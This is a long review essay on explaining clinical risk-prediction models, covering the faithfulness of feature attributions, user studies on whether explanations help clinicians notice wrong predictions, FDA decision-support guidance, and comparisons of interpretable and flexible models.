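A network can predict risk correctly on average and still misrepresent what drives it, and an explanation that matches the network will reproduce the error. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measures agreement with the network separately from agreement with actual outcomes. Eshbaugh trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions and an ordinary linear regression to the costs themselves. The table gives R², the share of variance explained.

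| Model | Agreement with the network | Agreement with actual costs |
|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Linear regression fitted to the costs | – | 0.78 |

The linear model matched the network closely but predicted costs worse than a regression that ignored the network. Some gap in this direction is expected, because least squares finds the linear model that best fits the costs in its training data, but the size of the gap is harder to explain. If Eshbaugh had fitted and tested both linear models on the same people, the loss of 0.11 would mean that a linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is implausibly high. Some of the gap probably comes from how the models were fitted or from differences between training and test data.

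In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices in middle-income areas, then applied it to the highest-income areas. A linear model matched the network about equally well in both (an R² of about 0.65), but the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93. In the high-income areas, the linear model predicted prices better than the network it was meant to explain. The linear model's agreement with the network therefore did not show that the network had become much less accurate. These were single linear models for whole datasets, not local explanations, but the same problem applies to local explanations, because neither kind is fitted to the actual outcomes.

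### Relationships planted in simulated networks

With real patients, nobody knows the true relationships, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation has found them. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, used simulated patients instead. They generated cohorts of 20,000 adults with bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict death within a month. The inputs were ten clinical features and ten invented laboratory values, l₁ to l₁₀, each between 0 and 10. In some cohorts they planted a relationship in the log-odds, either a threshold,

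0.9·max(l₃ − 6, 0),

or an interaction that raises the risk only when two values are both high,

1.6·s(l₅)·s(l₈), with s(l) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(l − 5))).

They then asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to explain each network and write a simple model that reproduced its predictions. Given only the weights and no way to run code, it recovered the interaction from a network of 3,457 weights in one of three attempts. In the failed attempts, it calculated the gradient at a central point, with every laboratory value at 5, and applied it to all patients. The gradient was correct, but the resulting model was poor and included effects that did not exist.

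In the planted formulas, the slope at a point can mispredict the effect of a large change. The threshold term has a slope of zero at l₃ = 5, although raising l₃ to 9 adds 2.7 to the log-odds. The interaction term has a slope of 0.4 in both l₅ and l₈ at the central point, so the gradient predicts that raising l₅ from 5 to 8 adds 1.2. The actual increase is 0.4 if l₈ stays at 5, 0.8 if l₈ is 8, and almost nothing if l₈ is 2.

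With a tool for running calculations, Astra succeeded in all 39 runs on networks with a planted relationship, even when the network had 38,401 weights. A run succeeded if the relationship in the simple model had the right sign and at least half the strength it had in the network. The strengths were within 15% of the network's. In 12 of these runs, the tool gave access only to the network's predictions, and the results were as accurate as in the others. In 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship, Astra raised no false alarms at the places where Liu and Yang might have planted one.

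As with the cliff function, repeated queries revealed information that the gradient at a single point did not. However, the networks were small and the planted relationships had simple forms.

The experiments also show that an accurate description of a network can include relationships that don't exist in the patients. On networks with nothing planted, Astra still listed three to eight unexpected relationships per run. These were real features of the networks, typically changes of 0.3 to 0.5 in log-odds across a laboratory value's whole range, but they were noise from training. Three networks trained on different resamples of one cohort all contained an interaction between l₃ and l₁₀ that was absent from the simulated patients, so agreement between retrained networks does not prove that a relationship is real.

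In another experiment, Liu and Yang simulated deaths that go unrecorded because families take dying patients home. They lowered the recorded risk for women farmers over 65, and the trained network's log-odds for this group were 1.6 too low, enough to turn a risk of 30% into 8%. A faithful explanation would accurately show that the network predicts a lower risk for these women, and a clinician might conclude that they really are at lower risk. With the calculation tool, Astra found the group in all six runs by looking for patients whose predictions differed from what their separate features implied. A simple search script also found the group, in under a second, but put the age boundary at 70. Neither could have determined from the network alone whether the group's low risk was an error in the records.

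### Explanations of real clinical models

Real hospital data occasionally provide something to compare an explanation with. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, 2023) studied models that predict whether a ward patient will trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours. The hospital's system recorded which vital sign triggered each alert, such as low oxygen saturation. For every alert a model predicted correctly, the researchers checked whether the highest-ranked feature in the explanation matched the trigger.

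| Model and explanation method | All correct predictions | Top feature is an administrative one | Matches among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% | 75–80% |
| Network, SHAP | 69% | 13% | 75–80% |
| Network, deep Taylor decomposition | 73% | 2.7% | 75–80% |

Deep Taylor decomposition passes the network's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs. The methods differ almost entirely because of administrative features such as length of stay, which can never match a vital sign. When the cases attributed to these features are excluded, the match rate for the boosted trees rises from 48% to 76%.

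This comparison tests whether an explanation predicts what happens next, which is useful but doesn't measure faithfulness. A model might correctly rely on low oxygen saturation for a patient who then triggers the alert through low blood pressure. The 75–80% match rate is also hard to judge without knowing how often a fixed guess, such as always naming oxygen saturation, would have matched.

The methods agreed on the top feature for 84% of patients, but on the top two for only 20% and on the top three for less than 3%. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because respiratory rate, oxygen flow and oxygen saturation can all point to the same breathing problem. Still, a different method would almost always have given the clinician a different list of three features. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, Alalawi (2026) found similar disagreement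 on blood tests for liver disease, with SHAP and LIME sharing one to four of their top five features. Brankovic and colleagues conclude that explanations should not guide the choice of treatment unless different methods agree, changing the inputs changes the output, and the results match what happens to patients.

They tested only correct predictions. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi, 2026) also covers cases that the model missed. Its networks were used to detect a prolonged QT interval from images of single heartbeats. The QT interval is the time the heart's main chambers take to activate and recover, and a prolonged one can lead to a fatal rhythm. Hutchinson et al. measured faithfulness by altering the regions that an explanation marked as important and recording how far the predicted risk fell.

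In people with epilepsy from the UK Biobank, the better network detected 85 of 125 dangerous heartbeats at the first visit. The median faithfulness of guided backpropagation, a modified form of the input gradient, was 0.698 for the detected heartbeats and −0.092 for the 40 missed ones. For the missed heartbeats, then, altering the supposedly important regions tended not to lower the predicted risk. Other gradient methods showed a similar gap.

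Part of the gap may come from the measure. A missed heartbeat has a low predicted risk by definition, so the risk has less room to fall, and faithfulness closely followed the predicted risk (a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.96). The 125 heartbeats also came from only 17 people. But the result means that a clinician can't judge the explanations of missed cases by an average over correctly flagged ones. Such an average can also distort comparisons between networks. The better network had much higher average faithfulness, but on the 20 heartbeats that both networks caught, the advantage disappeared, and for three methods it reversed.

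### Checks before showing explanations

*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* places the interpretation of features after calibration and an analysis of whether the model improves decisions. That order makes sense because explaining a risk estimate is of little use if the estimate is several times too high. The 2025 checklist by Brankovic and colleagues has 14 items, including correctness, consistency and causal validity. They describe it as provisional, and it leaves many of the tests to the developer. A hospital could run the following tests.

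1. Compare predicted with observed deaths among recent local patients, then recalculate the coefficients from the corrected model. At a mortality of 12.9%, a hundred patients would give the constant a standard error of roughly 0.3, which is enough to expose a shift of 1.9. Estimating b takes many more.
2. Review a sample of patient records in each major group to see whether staff recorded deaths equally well.
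3. For a sample of patients, change the inputs by realistic amounts and run the network again. Include unlisted features and combinations that tend to change together, such as lactate and urine output. This needs only the network's predictions, so a vendor need not disclose the weights.
4. Ask the developer to retrain the network on shuffled outcomes. The coefficients that appear when there is nothing to find show how large a real one must be to deserve attention.
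5. Retrain on the real outcomes from different starting weights and count how often each patient's top three features recur. Frequent changes are a reason not to show the list, although stability doesn't prove that it is right.
6. Report faithfulness separately for deaths the model predicted, deaths it missed, false alarms and correctly predicted survivals.
7. Have clinicians mark the features whose values prompt treatment, and look for coefficients that change sign near the levels where treatment starts.
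8. Write the display so that it supports only the first reading. For a patient with a lactate of 4 mmol/L, it could read: "With a lactate of 2 and all other entries unchanged, the model's estimate would be 2.3% instead of 5%. This is not the expected effect of treatment."

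## Do explanations help clinicians notice wrong predictions?

Every risk model is wrong about some patients. A common argument for displaying explanations is that clinicians can use them to decide when to overrule the model. Researchers have tested this with clinicians and lay people, but have measured four different outcomes. Trust is an attitude, usually measured with a questionnaire. Acceptance is how far people move towards the model's advice. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so measuring it requires cases in which the prediction is known to be wrong.

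Trust, acceptance and accuracy can all rise while people get worse at noticing the model's errors. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and clinicians working alone decide correctly for 70% of those 80 and 70% of the other 20. With an explanation, they decide correctly for 90% of the 80 and 50% of the 20. Their overall accuracy rises from 70% to 82%, but they make the wrong decision for 10 of the 20 patients the model gets wrong, up from 6.

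### Seeing an exact explanation

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and every participant saw all eight. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments.

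The model was linear and the lists were complete, so the coefficients described the model exactly. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of seeing a faithful explanation.

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw two coefficients were the best at guessing the model's predictions. However, their price estimates for ordinary apartments were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than they were. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, so researchers using only a questionnaire would have found an effect that did not appear in the price estimates.

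The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. Both versions of the model added $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One test apartment, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price, making the prediction far too high. Participants who saw the coefficients could have worked this out, yet their estimates were closer to the wrong prediction than those of participants who did not see them. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country. For the other unusual apartment, which was real, people who had no model gave the best estimates, and those who saw coefficients gave the worst.

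Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment, and that guessing the model's prediction had anchored them to it. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before learning there was a model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the coefficients again made people correct the model less if they didn't get the message. People who got it corrected the model more, and the coefficients made no significant difference for them.

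People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices. But the number of features did not strongly affect whether people corrected the model's mistakes. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also found no evidence that the number of features affects people's ability to tell which of two models is more accurate. Sparsity may therefore make a model easier to predict without making its errors easier to notice. Clinicians might do better than these participants because they know more about patients than most people know about apartment prices.

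### Deliberately wrong sepsis predictions

*Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) is the clinical study closest to showing clinicians a short list of features beside a predicted risk. Six physicians, seven nurses or paramedics and four other healthcare professionals used two interfaces to a system that predicts sepsis risk. One interface showed a fixed summary of the most important features with a clinical interpretation, and the other let clinicians query the model interactively. Each participant assessed three patients with each interface, and in each set of three, two predictions were right and one was deliberately wrong.

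The clinicians moved towards the prediction whether or not it was right, so their accuracy rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong. The largest fall was 40 percentage points, for false alarms with the interactive tool. Average accuracy after seeing the predictions was similar for the two interfaces, at 72.5% (37 of 51 decisions) with the fixed summary and 74.5% (38 of 51) with the interactive tool.

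The interfaces differed more on the wrong predictions. With the fixed summary, 65% of the clinicians resisted them, compared with 47% with the interactive tool. The percentages that Fredriksdotter and colleagues report imply the following counts.

| Clinicians | Resisted with the fixed summary | Resisted with the interactive tool |
|---|---|---|
| With intensive-care experience | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
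| With less experience | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

More experienced clinicians appear to have been less likely to follow the wrong predictions, but the researchers did not test this statistically. The difference between the interfaces is only three people. Every prediction that participants saw came with an explanation, so the study shows that clinicians can follow wrong predictions despite an explanation, but not whether the explanation made this more or less likely.

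Running a network repeatedly can reveal jumps that its gradient misses, but a clinician with three patients to assess may not choose the queries that reveal them. With the interactive tool, clinicians' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.67 after they saw the prediction, without a matching gain in accuracy. They also took longer and found the tool harder to use. Fredriksdotter and colleagues recommend a simple display with interactive features available on request.

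### Heatmaps for biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment that did compare predictions with and without explanations. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. A model rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations. These were heatmaps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

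The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which clinicians saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Without a model's help, clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The accurate model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanatory heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models' predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help them recover the lost accuracy.

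The heatmaps did contain evidence of the bias. Those for the model that relied on age highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs. But a heatmap only shows where a model found its evidence, so a clinician has to work out that highlighted bones mean the model is responding to age. A list of coefficients would name age directly, but a clinician might still not realise that the model gave it far too much weight, because age is a plausible risk factor for pneumonia.

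Other experiments with images have had mixed results. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes an earlier study in which heatmaps made radiologists more accurate overall but less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports the clearest benefit for specialists. The 76 dermatologists in the study had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added; 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. The gain is an average over all cases, so it could have come from following correct predictions more often, catching more errors or both. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists'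 trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but neither measure shows whether they relied on the system appropriately.

### Persuasive text

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two large experiments, with separate results for correct and wrong predictions. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone saw a network's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can analyse images. For each participant, the network was right about ten images and wrong about two. The table shows how much the network's help changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

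| What people saw | Network right | Network wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Of the four formats, written explanations helped people most on average but did the most harm when the network was wrong. A developer who compared only average accuracy would therefore choose the format that left people least able to reject the network's errors. Written explanations had the best average because the network was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate network, written explanations would still have the best average as long as the network was right more than about 62% of the time.

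These explanations were plausible without being faithful. A separate network classified the moles, and GPT-4V wrote reasons to support whatever that network had predicted. When the network mistook an abnormal but harmless mole for melanoma, the text described the mole's shape, colour and border as signs of melanoma. Three dermatologists had rated the quality of all the explanations. When the network was right, people relied more on text than on heatmaps or similar images, especially when the explanations were low quality.

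In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in each photograph, choosing from hundreds of possible diagnoses. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and the network's help raised this by 21.5 points. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with written explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did make physicians' confidence correspond better to whether they were right.

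Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians were resilient to the network's errors. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the network's answer against their training. This fits the sepsis study, but the physicians' low starting accuracy probably contributed too. They started at 11.5%, which left little room to fall, whereas the lay people started at about 70%. Xu and colleagues caution that the two experiments are not directly comparable because the tasks were so different.

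When the network was wrong, people in both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. As in the apartment experiments, forming a judgement first seems to offer some protection against wrong predictions.

### Understanding, preference and acceptance

Clinicians can learn to read a list of feature contributions. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) tested 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians on eight assessments each. The clinicians interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of the 240 assessments. All 30 preferred the display with SHAP values, and in every assessment they said the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm reached its result.

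Clinicians must read an explanation correctly to catch errors, but the apartment experiments show that this is not enough. People who saw two coefficients understood the model well enough to predict its output, yet they corrected its mistakes less. People can also feel that they understand a model better when they do not. A clinician can read a SHAP value correctly and still wrongly conclude that it shows how the risk would respond to a small change in that feature.

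*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured clinicians' acceptance of a system's advice. The 63 participants were surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions before and after seeing the advice, which came with no explanation, with SHAP values or with a clinical explanation. The clinical explanation increased acceptance most, and clinicians who accepted more advice also tended to report more trust and satisfaction. More acceptance helps patients only if the advice is better than the clinician's own judgement when the two disagree. The lay people who read GPT-4V's explanations also accepted more advice, including the wrong advice.

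The explanations clinicians prefer may also differ from those that would answer their questions. Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure, using one patient's laboratory data. Most preferred SHAP to counterfactuals and anchors. Counterfactuals state how the inputs would have to change for the prediction to change. Anchors are rules meant to be sufficient for the prediction, so that it stays the same as long as their conditions hold, but the participants found them too superficial.

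For some decisions, researchers cannot measure appropriate reliance because nobody knows the right answer. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed 24 intensive-care clinicians using a model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the model but did not appear to change how often they agreed with it. Many followed parts of a recommendation and adjusted or delayed others, which the researchers call negotiation.

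*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, suggests judging each piece of displayed information by how it changes a clinician's reasoning. The researchers tested eight kinds of information with 25 physicians. One kind showed what was unusual about the patient, similar to the message that helped people price unusual apartments.

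### No clinical test of sparse gradients

None of these studies showed clinicians an explanation from a network trained to have sparse gradients. The clinical experiments used SHAP values, heatmaps, similar images, written text or other summaries of feature importance. Two user studies outside medicine come closer. Bhusal and colleagues had students rate gradient maps from adversarially trained networks, whose gradients are sparser, but the ratings measured trust. Plumb and colleagues had people use coefficients from a network trained for neighbourhood fidelity to reach a target price, but did not ask them to detect errors. Simpler evaluations are also rare. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of explanations in cardiology. Almost half of those studies did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals.

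A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to see a prediction alone, the prediction with three coefficients from an ordinary network, or the prediction with three from a gradient-penalised network. The researchers would need to choose patients for whom both networks predict the same risk, so that only the explanation differs. They would also need several kinds of error, because an explanation cannot reveal all of them:

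- If the network has learned that very low potassium is safe, the sign of the coefficient could alert a clinician.
- If someone has entered a lactate of 40 mmol/L instead of 4, the coefficient may look normal, and a display of the patient's values would be more useful.
- If the deciding fact is not among the inputs, such as a bleed that a doctor has just seen on a scan, even a perfect description of the network will not mention it.

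Such a trial would have to be much larger than the sepsis study. Suppose each clinician sees one wrong prediction, and half of those given no explanation resist it. If explanations raise that share to 65%, the trial needs about 170 clinicians in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### The US test of independent review

In the United States, whether a clinician can check a recommendation helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from that definition. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

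1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It works with medical information, such as laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a healthcare professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software as a device if it fails any of these criteria, though failing them does not make it illegal. The agency's current interpretation is in its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dated 29 January 2026. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used. The output should also give relevant information about the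 individual patient and point out missing or unexpected values. Developers should put the information that matters most for the decision first, to avoid overloading clinicians.

In one of FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because clinicians cannot find out which key variables influenced its recommendations. A short list of coefficients could help, but the software also fails because the developer does not adequately disclose its inputs or describe its training and validation data. If a network uses 47 features and displays three, the developer would still need to identify the other 44 and show which of the patient's values were missing.

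FDA does not set a minimum rate at which clinicians must catch wrong recommendations, although it notes that some developers may need usability testing. Software could therefore provide everything on FDA's list without making clinicians better at noticing errors, just as showing participants the coefficients did not make them better at noticing errors in the apartment experiments.

FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, whatever explanation it provides, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. FDA also says that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that FDA previously applied this limit under the third criterion and still has not explained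 which decisions count as time-critical.

In FDA's examples, software that detects sepsis and raises an alert is a device. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates 90-day and one-year mortality after a lung transplant to help with planning, provided it meets the other criteria. It does intend to regulate software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. These examples suggest that the invented intensive-care patient's network would be a device if a hospital used it to guide immediate escalation, even if the explanation's three coefficients were perfectly faithful.

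## Would a simpler risk model serve clinicians better?

A hospital could avoid any mismatch between a network and its explanation by using a risk model that clinicians can read directly. In a logistic regression on a few measurements, for example, the coefficients fully describe the model.

### Two arguments against explaining networks

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that medicine and criminal justice should use interpretable models. Rudin treats an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere, and its users can't tell where. Even a close imitation can use the wrong features. For example, a rule based on race could mimic a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, since both are correlated with race.

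This argument applies more to LIME than to the gradient, because the gradient does not imitate the network. The gradient's weakness is that it can be exact for one patient and still too narrow, as the cliff function showed.

Rudin's practical objections to black-box models apply no matter how the predictions are explained. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 inputs. If staff make an error on 1% of inputs, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. When the model is visible, a judge can also see that COMPAS-style scores don't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and can adjust for it.

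Rudin says that simple models are usually not much less accurate than complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features in a table, which strengthens the argument for using them. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading a model's results and then correcting the data. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes application might need a black box, but had not yet found one.

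Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also doubt that current explanations can support decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough validation and caution against requiring models to be explainable. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a 2020 talk, Ghassemi recommends using explanations to audit models. In her view, doctors mainly need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because it was developed on a different population.

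The same talk cited the apartment-price experiments, which are also a problem for Rudin's argument. Participants who saw the model's own coefficients corrected its mistakes less than those who did not. A readable model can remove the error in the explanation without making its users more critical. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, review such criticisms and find none that justifies abandoning explanations.

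### Additive models and the asthma curve

A generalised additive model is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. It computes

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d),

where each fⱼ is a curve that the software learns from the data. If every curve is a straight line, the model is a logistic regression. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, also added terms for selected pairs of features, which a reader can inspect as heat maps.

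If there are no pair terms, the slopes of the curves at a patient's values are the input gradient. The reader can also see the rest of each curve, so they don't have to assume that the slope stays the same. The difference in the lactate curve's height between two values is the exact change in log-odds, and any abrupt change in the curve would be visible.

Caruana and colleagues fitted such a model to 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.9% died. They wanted to decide who could safely stay at home. In a 1990s project with the same aim, neural networks had been the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another program in that project learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the records did have a below-average death rate, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive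 care and the treatment there lowered their risk. Sending them home because of that rule would have put them in danger.

The researchers knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they chose logistic regression because they could not tell what else the networks had learned.

The additive model also showed asthma lowering risk, and it showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The abstract of a later talk, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the old network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too. Nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had not produced a rule about it.

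A developer can repair an additive model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it. Deletion is only a partial repair, since the model then adds no risk for asthma, and the records contain little evidence of how asthmatic patients would fare without intensive care. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022) considers the original correct for a health insurer but not for treatment decisions.

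### Would a gradient have exposed it?

If the network had learned the asthma pattern, its gradient for asthma would probably have been negative for many patients. A full list of coefficients would have shown this, but a short list might not, since standardising shrinks the coefficients of uncommon conditions. If asthma lowers the log-odds by 0.5 and 10% of patients have it, its coefficient is only −0.15 per standard deviation. A gradient penalty could make the pattern even harder to find by shrinking this coefficient or moving part of the effect to a related feature, such as wheezing. A clinician who did see "asthma −0.15" beside a low risk might find it reassuring.

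A developer would have had a better chance of noticing the negative sign for asthma. Collecting gradients for thousands of patients, as Ross and colleagues did for laboratory values, would probably have revealed it. So would switching asthma from yes to no for every patient and rerunning the network, which also avoids treating a yes/no feature as continuous. This supports Ghassemi's preference for using explanations in audits. But the additive model has one asthma term for everyone, which a developer is much less likely to overlook.

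Visible curves can mislead too. The pneumonia data recorded a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, which meant that the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, yet the curve continues through that range as a flat line, which a reader could take as evidence that all these rates are equally safe.

An additive model can also be too long to read. Caruana and colleagues built one with 4,456 terms to predict hospital readmission within 30 days, and displayed the six largest terms for each of three patients. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, compared with an average of 9%. That is a difference of about 4.9 in log-odds, but the six displayed terms add up to 1.5. The display therefore omitted terms that account for about two thirds of the difference.

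### How much accuracy is at stake?

The additive readmission model predicted almost as well as boosted trees (a large sum of small decision trees). With pair terms, its AUC was 0.783, compared with 0.784 for boosted trees and 0.752 for logistic regression. On the pneumonia data, the same type of model had the highest AUC of the five methods, at 0.858, and logistic regression had the lowest, at 0.843. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, likewise found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

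Many recent clinical studies compare flexible models only with logistic regression. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* (2026) predicted in-hospital death using vital signs from the first 24 hours of intensive care. *Prediction of in-hospital death among patients admitted to a tertiary care hospital* (2025) predicted the same outcome across ten years of admissions, and *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) predicted it for patients with Alzheimer's disease. The other outcomes in the table are adverse events among breathless ambulance patients, from *Advancing a machine learning-based decision support tool for pre-hospital assessment of dyspnoea* (2025); complications of gynaecological cancer surgery, from *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026); and brain dysfunction in sepsis, from *Interpretable four-factor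 day-1 nomogram for predicting sepsis-associated encephalopathy in septic ICU patients* (2026).

| Outcome | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, best tree-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.728 | 0.803 |
| Death in hospital, all admissions | 0.904 | 0.916 |
| Death in hospital, Alzheimer's disease | 0.879 | 0.887 |
| Adverse events, breathless patients | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Complications of cancer surgery | 0.689 | 0.694 |
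| Brain dysfunction in sepsis | 0.740 | 0.739 |

Five of the six gaps are about 0.01 or less. The intensive-care gap is much larger and is the best evidence here against a general preference for logistic regression. It is weaker evidence against additive models, which the study did not include. Vital signs are often dangerous at both extremes, and an additive model can represent that with a curve, but a logistic regression on the raw values can't.

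The flexible models were not consistently better calibrated. In the Alzheimer's study, the average squared error of the predicted risks was 0.036 for boosted trees and 0.037 for logistic regression. In the ambulance study, all the models were well calibrated. In the sepsis study, the boosted trees' predictions were too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.73 (the b of the earlier correction, ideally 1), and the four-feature logistic regression would have led to better decisions at the usual risk thresholds. Results on training data can be misleading. In *Comparative Performance of 3 Analytical Models in Identifying Associated Factors* (2026), boosted trees scored 0.844 and logistic regression 0.753 on the training data, but on new patients they scored 0.658 and 0.665.

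Neural networks have also improved only slightly on simple models. The gradient-penalised sepsis network reached 0.827 against 0.809 for logistic regression, and on Hammer and colleagues' seven general datasets the regularised network averaged 0.818 against 0.820. Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues' 2025 review of models of chronic disease, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, found that tree-based methods were often better calibrated than deep networks.

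Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026), in *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, report a more dramatic failure, in which a neural network predicting diabetes from a telephone survey of 253,680 people had a balanced accuracy of only 0.579, compared with 0.746 for logistic regression and 0.752 for boosted trees. But the network's AUC was 0.818, close to the boosted trees' 0.830. By the researchers' conversion formula, that AUC corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.74, so the low balanced accuracy was probably due to the cut-off rather than the network's ranking of patients.

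Their results also suggest that adding measurements can improve accuracy more than using a better model. For diabetes defined by a blood test, they estimated that the best possible balanced accuracy was 0.711 with a questionnaire alone and 0.762 with physical and laboratory measurements added. That gain is more than four times the difference between logistic regression and boosted trees on the same data.

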